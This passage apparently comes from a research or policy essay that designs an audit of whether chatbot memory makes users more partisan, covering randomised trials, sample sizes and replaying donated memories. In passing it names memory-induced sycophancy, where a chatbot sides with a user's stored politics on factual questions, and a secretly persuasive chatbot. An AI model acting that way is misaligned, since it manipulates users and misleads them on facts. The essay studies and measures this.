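*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial of this kind, run at Google DeepMind. The researchers randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots: one that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one that received a profile based on a questionnaire. The participants discussed relationships, not politics, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation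 did. A political trial therefore needs a memory-off group that uses the chatbot about as much as the other groups do. An auditor who only compared people before and after the trial could mistake the effects of daily chatbot use for the effects of memory.

#### New and existing users

The auditor should run the trial separately on new and existing users because, as with X's algorithm, turning memory off may not undo an effect that memory has already had.

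New users are harder to find, because people who have never used a popular chatbot are now unusual and an existing user who opens a fresh account isn't really new. The developer could randomise people as they sign up, or hold back a new version of the memory feature from some users at launch.

#### How many people

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

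Here *d* is the smallest effect the auditor wants to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. With new and existing users, each with memory on or off, there are four groups:

| Smallest effect to detect | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, as in the DeepMind trial | 175 | 700 |
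| 0.12, the effect of X's algorithm on opinions | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 0.06, half of that | 4,360 | 17,400 |
| 0.034, the effect of the secretly persuasive chatbot | 13,600 | 54,300 |

An independent team could manage the second row, which is about the size of the experiment on X. Probably only the developer could manage the last row.

An audit may need more or fewer people than these numbers suggest. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, not 175, because they wanted at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect and had to correct for testing several outcomes. Dropout also raises the number needed. On X, about 18 percent of those who finished the first survey never finished the second, and at that rate the auditor would have to start with about 5,300 people to end up with 4,360. Gauthier and colleagues, however, detected the effect of 0.12 with only about 600 people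 per group. They adjusted for participants' characteristics beforehand, which removes some of the random variation. If the auditor wants to show that the effect on new users differs from the effect on existing ones by 0.12, each group has to be twice as large, about 2,180.

#### Which way is "more partisan"?

If memory makes a chatbot agree with everyone, liberals may move left and conservatives right. The average opinion would then stay the same, and an auditor who compared only averages would find no effect. The auditor should instead score each person's change in the direction they initially leaned, and analyse people with no clear leaning separately. The auditor should register this measure before the trial starts.

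#### Replaying donated histories

The trial would show whether memory changes people's opinions, but not which answers changed them. To investigate that, the auditor could ask participants to donate their histories, then load a donor's stored memories into a fresh copy of the chatbot and ask it a fixed set of political questions. The auditor would do this rather than replay whole conversations, which can stop making sense once the chatbot answers differently. The auditor would also put the same questions to a copy with no memories and a copy with only the political memories removed. If removing the political memories doesn't change the answers, the chatbot may be inferring the user's politics from something else.

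Users can supply much of the material. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under EU law. The files recorded which model wrote each answer and included 2,050 memory entries, 96 percent of which ChatGPT had saved without the user asking. About 7 percent of the entries contained information in the EU's specially protected categories, which include political opinions, although health was the most common. Many donors may therefore have few or no political memories, so the auditor would need a lot of donors. *Bowling with ChatGPT* got 300 donors through a website built for the purpose.

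Getting the memories back into a chatbot is harder. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to give ChatGPT a political persona, they once needed eight prompts to get it to save a view. An auditor can't do that for hundreds of donors and be sure the stored wording matches the original. A developer could load the entries directly into a test version of the product.

The auditor also has to decide which differences count as a problem. A chatbot that remembers where someone lives and tells them about their local candidates is working as it should. *PersistBench* (2026) offers a usable definition of the problematic kind, which it calls memory-induced sycophancy. A chatbot fails when it uses a stored belief or trait to side with the user on a question that deserves a neutral, factual answer whoever is asking. By that standard, a chatbot should give a Republican and a Democrat the same answer about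 whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020. The definition doesn't help much with questions of value such as abortion, where the auditor can only report the difference.

#### Fixing the model version

The developer may update the model during the seven weeks. In the randomised trial, an update would reach both groups, so the comparison would stay fair, but the result would be an average over two products. In the replay, an update could make the comparison unfair if the auditor had tested the copies with memory before it and the copies without memory after it. Running the tests in random order reduces that risk. Hagar's software records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always refer to the same model.

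Ideally, the developer would freeze one version for the participants. If it refuses, for instance because it needs to fix a security flaw, the next best thing would be a dated log of every change.

#### Who could supply the access

| Step | Access needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise existing users | A setting that turns memory off | Participants, if the product has one |
| Randomise new users | Control of the setting at sign-up | The developer |
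| Measure opinions | Surveys before and after | A polling firm |
| Collect histories | Exported conversations and memories | Participants |
| Replay histories | A test version that accepts loaded memories | The developer |
| Fix the model | A frozen version or a log of changes | The developer |
| Check that people got the right setting | Account records | The developer, or an embedded evaluator who can inspect them |
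| Measure how much politics people discuss | Usage data | Participants for themselves; for everyone else the developer, or in the EU a regulator acting on a vetted researcher's request |

None of these steps requires the model's weights or activations, which companies most fear losing. The developer would mainly contribute a test version, some control over settings, and records of what it did. Providing these would take engineering time, and a test version that accepts loaded memories would need protection against misuse, but competitors would gain very little from them.

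If the developer refuses, an independent team can still run the half of the trial that uses existing users, collect donated histories, and manually add roughly similar memories to a few test accounts. An effect found in that trial would be hard to dismiss, but the developer could not fairly cite a null result as proof that memory is politically harmless, because the research on X suggests an effect would appear in the missing half.
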